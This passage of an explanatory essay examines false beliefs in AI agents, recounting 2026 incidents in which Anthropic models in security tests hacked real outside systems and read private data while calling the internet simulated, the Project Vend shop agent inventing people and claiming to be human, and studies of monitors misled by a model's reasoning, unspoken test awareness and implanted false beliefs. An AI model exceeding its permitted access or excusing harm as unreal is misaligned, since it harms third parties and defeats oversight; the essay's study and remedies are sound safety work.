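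The model also seems to have believed it was working in a replica partly because that belief let it continue the task. When researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it left them alone but always went on to look for others that might be simulated. When they instead told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

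In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which another model, an early version of Opus 4.6, did try to give up. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it recognised that the task was impossible and used a command to abort it, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

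Opus 4.6 believed that success was impossible, which would release a single-minded agent from its intention, but the command for ending the task was itself an effector, and it was broken. The broken command explains why the run continued but not why the model broke in, since it could have spent the remaining time harmlessly. In its reasoning, the model never described the environment as simulated or questioned whether it had permission. In about 1% of its steps, it considered that a machine might be unrelated to the exercise.

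### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In its July post, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own goals or limits). This was because the models had kept to their assigned task and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they found was simulated, and because the newest of the three had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic still thought that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

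Without the operational failure, the test environment would have been sealed and no outside organisation would have been harmed. But the models would still have been ready to ignore contrary evidence or to assume that they had permission, and the sealed environment would only have hidden this.

Anthropic changed its position within six weeks. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic wrote that its first report should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now called the incidents serious and was most concerned about Mythos 5. It still found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or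 tried to hide what it had done.

A monitoring program had the same weakness as the July report. Anthropic tested whether its existing monitor, itself a version of Claude, would have caught Mythos 5. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning described a simulation and the monitor treated the actions as having no real consequences. With only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

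An incident in Britain is also evidence against a purely operational explanation. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection was not the cause. Anthropic's September assessment does not cover this incident, and Mythos 5 may have had different beliefs about its situation in this case.

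Training may have made the models too ready to believe they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act in a mock website or application by saying that nothing there was real. It was right about the environment each time, just as the delivery robot's wheel count gave the right position as long as the floor was clean. But Anthropic did not find a definite cause for the bias, and mild forms of it did not become more common as training went on.

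In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those, it had described the environment or the people in it as fake. This time the belief was true, so the experiment can't show what the model would have done if it had been wrong, or fully settle what part the belief played in the original incident.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a case from January did not come to light until August. The much larger search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious.

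METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the hacking incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. On 5 November, METR published a study of the speed of Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from the investigation. METR accepts no payment for such work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

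### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Claudius was told in its prompt that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs, the company that ran the experiment with Anthropic, could do physical work for it, such as restocking, for an hourly fee.

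On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons.

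The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius was alarmed and tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius then realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which also never took place, in which security staff explained that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop. Its false belief about the joke had corrected its false belief that it was a person, much as a two-metre head start could cancel out the delivery robot's wheel slip.

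Claudius's promise to deliver goods in person belongs with the errors in an agent's action model, because Claudius never had an effector for carrying goods. Repairs could not have made the action available, as they could for a robot with a worn gear, and neither could a change in circumstances. The customers and products were real, and Claudius could have paid Andon Labs to deliver the goods, so the intention was impossible only because it included delivering them in person. Its dealings with Sarah had a different defect, since any plan that relied on her referred to somebody who didn't exist. The same defect appeared at another point in the experiment, when Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

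If we ascribe to Claudius the belief that it was a person, the promise makes sense. But the ascription conflicts with the prompt, which is the nearest thing Claudius had to a stored belief about what it was. Claudius may also have been only playing a part, and Anthropic described it as seeming to fall into role-playing a human. The company did not know what set off the episode or why it ended, but it mentioned that Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in the set-up. For example, its designers had told it that it was using email when it was using Slack.

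Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of its customers and check prices in a web browser. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made it look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Previously, it had given low prices and optimistic delivery dates without checking. Its new prices were higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic, and money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

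Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude-based agent called Seymour Cash. This helped less, because the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a future date, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

Claudius still misjudged what it was entitled to do in the second phase, though the account describes no repeat of the identity episode. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and someone had to tell it that it had no authority to hire anyone. When the staff voted on a name for the new manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for one name. Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the manager with choosing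 one, and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive.

### Who supplied the false belief

In the security tests, Anthropic introduced the original false belief by telling the models that they had no internet access. An engineer could have found this error by comparing the prompt with the network, without studying the model. In the shop, the model produced the false belief itself. The prompt correctly said that Claudius was a digital agent, so checking the prompt against the facts would not have revealed the error.

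The two kinds of error therefore call for different corrections. Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise. Claudius already had a true description of itself and contradicted it. The Mythos 5 case falls between the two, because its operators gave it the idea that it was in a simulation, but Mythos 5 itself took the date of 2026 as proof.

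## Does a language model have beliefs that can be false?

A language model has a prompt and weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. As it produces each word, it computes activations, temporary numbers that depend on the prompt and the weights. Any of these might contain something like a belief, but none is labeled as one, and the model has no belief base that an engineer could print out.

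The prompt is the easiest place to look for a language model's beliefs, but it can be a poor guide to them, as it was when Claudius, a model running a shop, claimed to be a person. The best evidence that a language model can have a false belief comes from experiments in which researchers trained one on documents that treated a falsehood as fact. The model then relied on the falsehood in tasks that never mentioned it, and defended it in argument. Models abandoned falsehoods more easily when researchers only put them in the prompt.

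### Predicting words and playing parts

One reason to deny that language models have beliefs is that their basic task is to predict text. Given the words "New Orleans is in", a model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. To write a longer text, it picks a likely word, adds it to the prompt and repeats. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

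They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Natural selection rewards only the spread of genes, yet people track the truth about many things, partly because it helped their ancestors survive. Tracking which statements are true could likewise help a model predict text. This reply shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but not that any existing model does.

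Shanahan and colleagues give a different account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), comparing a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. The opening of a conversation fits many possible characters, and each further line narrows the range, but no single character is fixed in advance. On this account, we can say what a character believes without saying that the model believes it. Claudius's belief that it could wear a blazer would belong to a character, just as the belief that Desdemona is unfaithful belongs to Othello and not to the actor.

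An actor playing Othello still knows that Desdemona is innocent, and would say so if somebody stopped the play and asked. If a model is only playing a part, it should also retain the true information and return to it when pressed. To test this, researchers need a way to recognise a belief in a model.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. This is harder to do with a language model, which can't collect its winnings and might not care about money. But researchers can read and change every activation in a model and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for some way it marks sentences as true or false.

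Researchers usually test for beliefs with a probe, a small separate program that receives the model's activations for a sentence, but not the sentence itself, and estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for what a probe finds, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, which means the marks should mostly be right about things the model should have learned. Researchers can test this with settled facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Accuracy is required because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. Once a probe has proved reliable on settled facts, researchers can use it to look for the model's mistakes.

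Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with each other. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite marks. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts with no negated sentences. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had picked up something other than truth that coincided with truth in the original set.

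Uniformity means that the model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject. Researchers can test it by training a probe on sentences about cities and trying it on sentences about numbers. The pattern that separates true sentences from false ones can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

The last standard, use, requires the marks to affect what the model writes. Suppose a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that they mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now chooses the newspaper, it was using the mark as one would use a belief. The delivery robot's "dusty floor" entry would fail this test because the robot never uses it in planning.

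A probe can do well on one or two of these standards and still fail to detect belief. For instance, "true" and "true and believed by most Westerners" both apply to almost every settled fact, so a probe for the second would look like an accurate probe for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may contain nothing that meets all four standards. In that case, they think it would not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

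### Predicting a model from outside

Interpretationists, following Dennett, do not require an internal mark. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who say that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the intentional stance, with those beliefs and desires, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on this definition.

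Researchers gave language models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, social science experiments with unknown results, and games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the one with a secret role. For each case, they asked 16 questions that depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to vote the player out or accept a bet.

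Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number, *z*, which stands for the model's degree of belief and lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of a yes follows the rule

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) and βⱼ is positive. A stronger belief therefore always makes a yes more likely. The restriction is needed because a more flexible rule could make one number fit any behaviour at all, much as a strange enough planner can make any goal fit a robot's movements.

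For the most capable models, the value of *z* fitted to some of the answers predicted the others well. When two cases had different outcomes, the prediction ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Describing the belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were harder to predict and more sensitive to wording. For example, they often acted only at a higher probability if the question described the action as a bet, even when the stakes were the same.

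By this standard, the strongest models have beliefs, and those beliefs can be false because the calculation of *z* uses only the model's answers, not the truth about the case. If all 16 answers fit a *z* of 0.9 for a player who is not the werewolf, the model has a confident false belief about that player.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions a related argument that applies Millikan's theory of language to these models. The review argues that even if a model's words have meaning because the model uses a link between its internal states and the world, this would not justify attributing mental states to it.

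*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that attributing beliefs to language models is often helpful, but raises a more practical difficulty. A model's beliefs change easily with the context, and it readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Smolin and Wilder's experiment covered only single decisions about fixed descriptions, so it does not show that one value of *z* would predict an agent's behaviour over hundreds of actions.

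### Teaching a model to bake at the wrong temperature

Researchers can also deliberately install a false belief in a model and see what the model does with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts in *Believe It or Not*, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. The false facts ranged from plausible news items to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

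Slocum and colleagues compared three ways to implant a fact in a language model. First, they put the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions that another model had written. Second, they edited the model's weights directly, one short claim at a time. The third method was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes articles, textbook pages and other documents that take the fact for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. Slocum's team used 40,000 such documents and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

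They tested whether a model would apply the fact by giving it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had the fact in their prompt or had been trained on documents generally relied on it, except when it was absurd. Direct editing mostly failed to make models use the fact.

The first and third methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models' answers. They told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Extra thinking time made no consistent difference in a test with six facts and a model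 built for reasoning. One answer included the common advice of 350°F but still concluded that 450°F was correct.

The trained beliefs were weakest where they contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is a failure of coherence across tasks.

Slocum and colleagues also used an ordinary truth probe, which classified most of the implanted facts as true, whether they came from documents or from the prompt. This counts against relying on such a probe alone, because the prompted models often abandoned those same facts in argument. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, identified most of the falsehoods. Among the most plausible document-trained facts, it missed all the events set after the model's original training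 data ended and three of the five set before.

A belief should also affect what an agent learns later, and document training has been less successful at achieving this. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can become badly behaved in general, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts present the cheating as acceptable. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to get the same protection by training models on documents that described such cheating as acceptable. The models then spoke favourably of cheating and were more approving of their own, but they still became strongly misaligned once they had learned to cheat. Their new opinion did not override the existing association between cheating and bad behaviour, at least at the scale of these experiments.

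In the security tests, the false statement about internet access was in the prompt, where a false statement usually has only a weak effect on what a model believes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to strengthen that effect. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its document. They then put new false facts in the marked part. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a typical question was how far above sea level Canada's capital is.

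An answer counted as showing belief only if the model relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the share of answers showing belief rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Before training, when the model went along with a fact, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. The trained model was still easier to talk out of its new beliefs than a model trained on documents about a single fact.

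Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and the measured rate of belief rose further. But they warn that the reward may have taught the model to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before.

### Playing Darwin

Similar tests can help distinguish playing a role from believing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters who held some views now known to be false. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, might say that an invisible substance called the aether carries light waves.

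The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice. The model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Next they made it assert one of the character's false claims and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. Finally, they measured how far the training had moved a truth probe's score for the claim, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

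They compared this training with two others. One was a more intensive form of character training, which included the character's principles and self-descriptions. The other trained the model on harmful medical advice, which can make a model malicious on many subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They used different false claims for the malicious model, including denials of historical atrocities.

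| Training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Intensive character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Harmful medical advice | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The first row fits the comparison with an actor. The model defended 65% of the claims that were true and acceptable to the character, but only 14% of the character's false claims. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character.

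The second row fits the comparison less well. With enough training, a model that plays a character may start to treat some of the character's opinions as true. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may respond to how plausible or likely a sentence is rather than to belief. They also found that describing a character in the prompt barely changed the probe's output, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that a prompt arguing for a claim made their probe classify the claim as true. The results may differ because one kind of prompt described a person and the other argued for a claim.

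Nobody has published such tests of Claudius during its identity crisis. Its return to work fits the role-play account, but its early resistance to correction is what we would expect if it believed what it was saying.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not accurately report any beliefs the model has, because it can leave out something the model has recognised or state something that does not guide the answer.

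*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute that illustrate the first problem. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.5 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified tests 12.5% of the time. The newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested without being asked 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so only 2.3% of the time. Someone who read only these spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. The models' answers don't settle whether they suspected a test during the interaction, though, because they may have considered the possibility only when asked.

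A model can take a prompt for a test without saying so in its reasoning. To study this, Donnelly and colleagues made a model that seldom mentions tests in its reasoning but prints the sign § in its answer when it takes a prompt for a test. On one set of multiple-choice exam questions, it printed the sign in 99.7% of its answers. When told in the prompt that this was not an evaluation, it printed the sign in 0.1%.

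They then checked whether three ways of reading a model's activations could predict the sign. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each method had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. They meant this to be an easy case, since the model relied on obvious cues such as the format of exam questions. The model rarely printed the sign in tool-use tasks, so the result may not apply to agents.

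*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) illustrates the second problem. The researchers gave a small model false beliefs about what a user had asked for. In one case, it came to believe that a user who wanted a haiku had also asked for a sonnet, and when challenged, it insisted that the user had. Under another condition, it wrote the haiku, but its reasoning still contained the false belief. The published examples include only one run per case, so they show that a model's answer can fail to match its reasoning, but not how often this happens.

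Written reasoning can still influence what a model does next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, so the models were partly forming their beliefs as they wrote.

The evidence on actions is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding or removing statements about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and a 2026 study of openly available models in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers. A sentence in a model's reasoning may therefore be an important cause of its next action in some settings but make little difference in others.

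### Did it believe this was a simulation?

When Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated, it may have believed this, gone along with what its operator had said, or written it because the idea let it continue with the task. Sutradhar and Roger faced a similar difficulty when they measured whether facts about a model's own situation changed its behaviour. They did not claim that the model believed these facts, because it might only have been going along with what it was told.

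Researchers could test whether a model believes a claim or acts on it only because it is convenient by giving the model several choices that depend on whether the claim is true, only some of which help it finish the task. Suppose they stop a run just before the model publishes a malicious package, and let *z* be the model's probability that the target is real. If the target is simulated, a model that holds back loses the flag, which we can count as a loss of 1. If the target is real, publishing does 19 units of harm. Holding back is then better when 19*z* is greater than 1 − *z*, or when *z* is above 5%.

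The researchers also let the model warn the target's owner. An unnecessary warning wastes 1 unit of effort, and a necessary one prevents 19 units of harm, so a warning is worthwhile when *z* is above the same 5%. A model that puts *z* at 1% should publish the package and send no warning. If it publishes and also sends the warning, no single value of *z* explains both choices, and its statement that the target is simulated looks like an excuse.

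The model might instead give less weight to one kind of harm than the other. Researchers could check this by changing the stakes and seeing whether each decision switches at the right point, as Smolin and Wilder did with bets and penalties for errors.

It is harder to tell whether a model believes a statement or is just going along with the operator. Researchers could ask the model to set its instructions aside and say what it thinks, since models given a false fact in their prompt often abandoned it under this kind of pressure in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. But the request is a hint that something is wrong, so researchers would also need to try it with true statements in the prompt. If the model gave up true and false statements equally often, that would only show that it yields to pressure.

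The most direct test would check whether the model uses a representation of its situation as simulated when it acts. Anthropic's replays did part of this by changing the text, which affected what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Researchers could also leave the text alone and change the activations that carry the representation. If the model then stopped its attack, it would have been relying on more than the words it had written. But researchers would first have to find those activations, and the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried could not reliably detect a simpler belief about being tested.

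## What can designers do about it?

Designers can monitor the assumptions behind an agent's beliefs, let it relearn what its actions do, and prove that it chooses sensibly given what it believes. For language-model agents, Anthropic has changed what it tells its models and how it checks their test environments. All these remedies rest on design assumptions too. A 2025 power cut in San Francisco broke one such assumption, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road to wait for human help.

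### Monitoring the assumptions behind beliefs

The delivery robot pushed at a wall because its program always counted one wheel turn as half a metre. Its designer could have recorded this as an assumption and given the robot a way to check it. For example, the robot could count its wheel turns between the corridor's numbered markers. The five metres between markers take 10 turns on a clean floor and about 11.1 when the wheels slip by 10%. The designer could set an alarm at 10.5 turns, which corresponds to a slip of about 5%.

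Such a monitor can also distinguish slipping from a misread marker. If the camera misreads one number, the robot seems to be in the wrong place at that marker and in the right place at the next, whereas slipping adds the same error at every metre.

A slip of 3% would not trigger the alarm, but over 20 metres it would leave the robot 60 centimetres short, too far from the door to open it. A lower setting would catch this but cause more false alarms. Dust thick enough to make the wheels slip might also hide the markers, so the program should treat a missing marker as a warning. The monitor would never detect a bricked-up door, because that breaks a different assumption.

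In automated driving, the established way to write assumptions down is the operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering society whose definitions the industry widely uses, defines it as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, which can include road type, area, weather, time of day and traffic. A designer might specify mapped city streets, speeds below 40 miles per hour and no snow. The car then needs to detect when it is leaving these conditions and have a fallback, such as stopping somewhere safe.

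An operational design domain can be much larger than the design range, because it is defined only by the conditions that somebody thought to list. An ordinary city street in the evening would satisfy most such lists, but on a street like that, the Cruise robotaxi's software wrongly assumed that the objects it was tracking would show which side of the car had been hit.

Written assumptions can be useful before a machine runs. If ispace had recorded the largest sudden drop in the ground that its lander's altitude filter could accept, an engineer could have compared that figure with the drop at the crater rim on the new route.

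### Relearning what actions do

To detect a worn gear in its arm, the robot has to compare the result of each action with the result its action model predicts. A monitor on the wheels would not detect this fault.

Dennis and Fisher's *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages* gives each action a condition for success, one for failure and one for aborting it partway. While the action runs, the agent suspends the goal but keeps updating its beliefs. In their example, a robot at (0, 1) sets out for (0, 2), but its damaged motors take it along a curve. At one check it is at (0.5, 1.5), about 0.71 from its target. At the next it is at (0.6, 1.6), about 0.72 away. The distance has grown, so the robot aborts the move and stops its motors. If the motors are still running half a second later, it records that the abort has failed too.

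Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, describe BDI agents that also correct the action model. The procedure has four steps:

1. After each action, the agent compares its new beliefs with the effects it expected. It logs a success or a failure, along with the change in its beliefs.
2. The log holds a fixed number of recent entries. When an action's failures in the log reach a threshold, the agent stops relying on its description of that action.
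3. The agent weights the failed attempts 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the oldest to the newest. It adds up the weights of identical results and takes the result with the highest total as the action's new effect.
4. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that starts from the old action's preconditions and achieves its old effect. The agent puts this sequence in place of the action throughout its plans.

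The fourth step adapts a 2019 method by Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher. Their method left the failed action out of later planning, but the newer version lets the planner use that action with its corrected effect.

The running example is a robot that patrols numbered waypoints. Debris piles up between waypoints 0 and 1, and the log fills with failures:

| Attempt to move from 0 to 1 | Where the robot ended up | Outcome | Weight |
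|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | success | none |
| Second | 3 | failure | 1 |
| Third | 3 | failure | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | failure | 3 |
| Fifth | 0 | failure | 4 |

Ending at 3 scores 1 + 2 = 3, and staying at 0 scores 3 + 4 = 7. The robot concludes that the action now does nothing, so it needs another route from 0 to 1, such as through 3. If all four failures had ended at 3, it would have learned that the action leads there. The planner could then use the action to reach 3 and add a move from 3 to 1.

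Stringer and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a robot patrolled five waypoints, from 0 to 4. They changed the move from 0 to 1 so that it took the robot to 2 instead. The four moves in the robot's plan were always available, and every other move between waypoints was available with a set probability. They ran the simulation ten times at each probability.

| Probability that each extra move was available | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
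|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans repaired, out of 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These results mostly reflect whether a repair existed. The robot could still reach waypoints 2, 3 and 4, so it needed a move from at least one of them to waypoint 1. If each of these three moves is available independently with probability *p*, the chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. That is 27% when *p* is 10% and 87.5% when *p* is 50%, close to the success rates in the table. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds a detour when one exists, but Stringer and colleagues call it an open question how often a real robot would have one.

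The method also assumes that the agent perceives its surroundings accurately. On the dusty morning, the delivery robot would log several failed pushes and wrongly conclude that pushing no longer opens the side door. This would stop it pushing at the wall, but on a clean floor the next day it might avoid a door that works. A worn gear and a bricked-up door would produce the same log, but the robot should apply the lesson to every door if the gear is worn and only to the side door if that door is bricked up. The method can't yet generalise from one door to others, or learn that an action works only in certain circumstances.

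Sensor noise may also cause trouble, because the method treats each complete change in beliefs as a single outcome. If the robot sometimes notices a second robot on arrival, the method counts that as a different outcome. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023), another version of the paper, says that the simulation left out real sensor noise and describes preparations for a trial on a wheeled rover.

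A repair can also break a later step. Suppose the delivery robot enters through the loading bay instead of the side door and leaves the bay's shutter open. If the next step in the plan requires a closed shutter, the robot can't continue. The planner would not detect this in advance because it considers only the action it is replacing.

### Verifying choices, given beliefs

An agent with true beliefs and an accurate action model can still choose badly. In an earlier example, builders told the delivery robot that they had bricked up the side door, but the robot kept trying to use it because its programmer had planned only for locked doors. Verification can find this kind of mistake before the robot leaves the workshop.

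Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a logical formula is true in all of them. For the delivery robot, one such formula might be

□(B(side door bricked up) → ◇I(wait for a person)).

Here □ means "at all times", ◇ means "at some later time", and B and I stand for the robot's beliefs and intentions. The model checker would try a run in which the builders' message arrives, find that the robot never forms the intention to wait, and report that run to the programmer.

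A conventional safety proof would try to establish □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead check □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They give several reasons for verifying beliefs rather than facts about the world. Proving something about the world requires a model of it, and any such model contains simplifications that users, and even the people who built it, may overlook. An agent has a finite number of choices, but their effects in the world are typically infinite. It is also fair to ask whether an agent would decide as a human operator would, given the same information.

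The model checker feeds the agent every possible combination of percepts, so the result doesn't depend on how the world behaves. With five yes-or-no percepts, the delivery robot could receive any of 32 combinations at each step. This makes the search large, but it includes combinations that the designer would not have thought to test.

A designer who wants a conclusion about the world can then add assumptions as separate statements. For example:

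- □(I(push) → B(at door)) is a fact about the program, which the model checker can verify.
- □(B(at door) → at door) is an assumption about the sensors, the map and the floor.
- □(I(push) → at door) follows from both.

On the dusty morning the second statement is false, so the third no longer follows. The first is still true, because the robot pushed only when it believed it was at the door. Verification shows the designer which assumption the robot's success depends on, but it can't stop the robot from pushing at a wall.

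The choice of formula also matters. Suppose the Cruise robotaxi had been a BDI agent, and its designers had verified that it would never move while it believed somebody was underneath. The car would have met this requirement, because it had no such belief. A better requirement, which the car would have failed, is that it moves only if it believes nobody is underneath. The formula □B¬bad is similarly strict, since it requires the agent to believe there is no danger, although Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it more weakly, as never believing that something bad happens.

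Relearning makes verification harder, because a proof about the old plans doesn't cover the repaired ones. Stringer and colleagues suggest verifying the repaired plans while the agent is idle. But their model checker is usually very slow, so this may not work for an agent that needs a repair quickly.

### What Anthropic changed after July 2026

A language model has no library of plans for a model checker to check, so its developers have to rely more on what they tell it, what they let it access and how they monitor it. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its hacking tests had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices that it also follows.

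Designers can check the test environment. A test should have no internet access by default, and somebody should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs, testers should have the model try to break out of the environment, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target will often look for another way to finish.

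Testers should state in every prompt the permitted targets and actions and the limits of the network. They should write these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

Designers can tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no internet access. The claim assumes that the network is configured correctly. If it isn't, a model that trusts the claim may take a working connection as a sign that the internet is simulated. The instruction applies whether or not the connection works, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the internet is real.

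An instruction can still be ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. A prompt that identified the permitted target by name might not have prevented this. A list of permitted network addresses would be safer.

Instructions may also become less effective during a long run. The reminders to Mythos 5 did so within three turns, and in a real run the opening prompt may be hundreds of turns back. But Anthropic's replays began after the model had already started in the wrong direction, and a clear instruction at the start might have prevented this.

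Giving a model a way to abandon an impossible task also works better early on. The research model always gave up if it had this option when it lost its target. If it got the option only after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns just 40% of the time.

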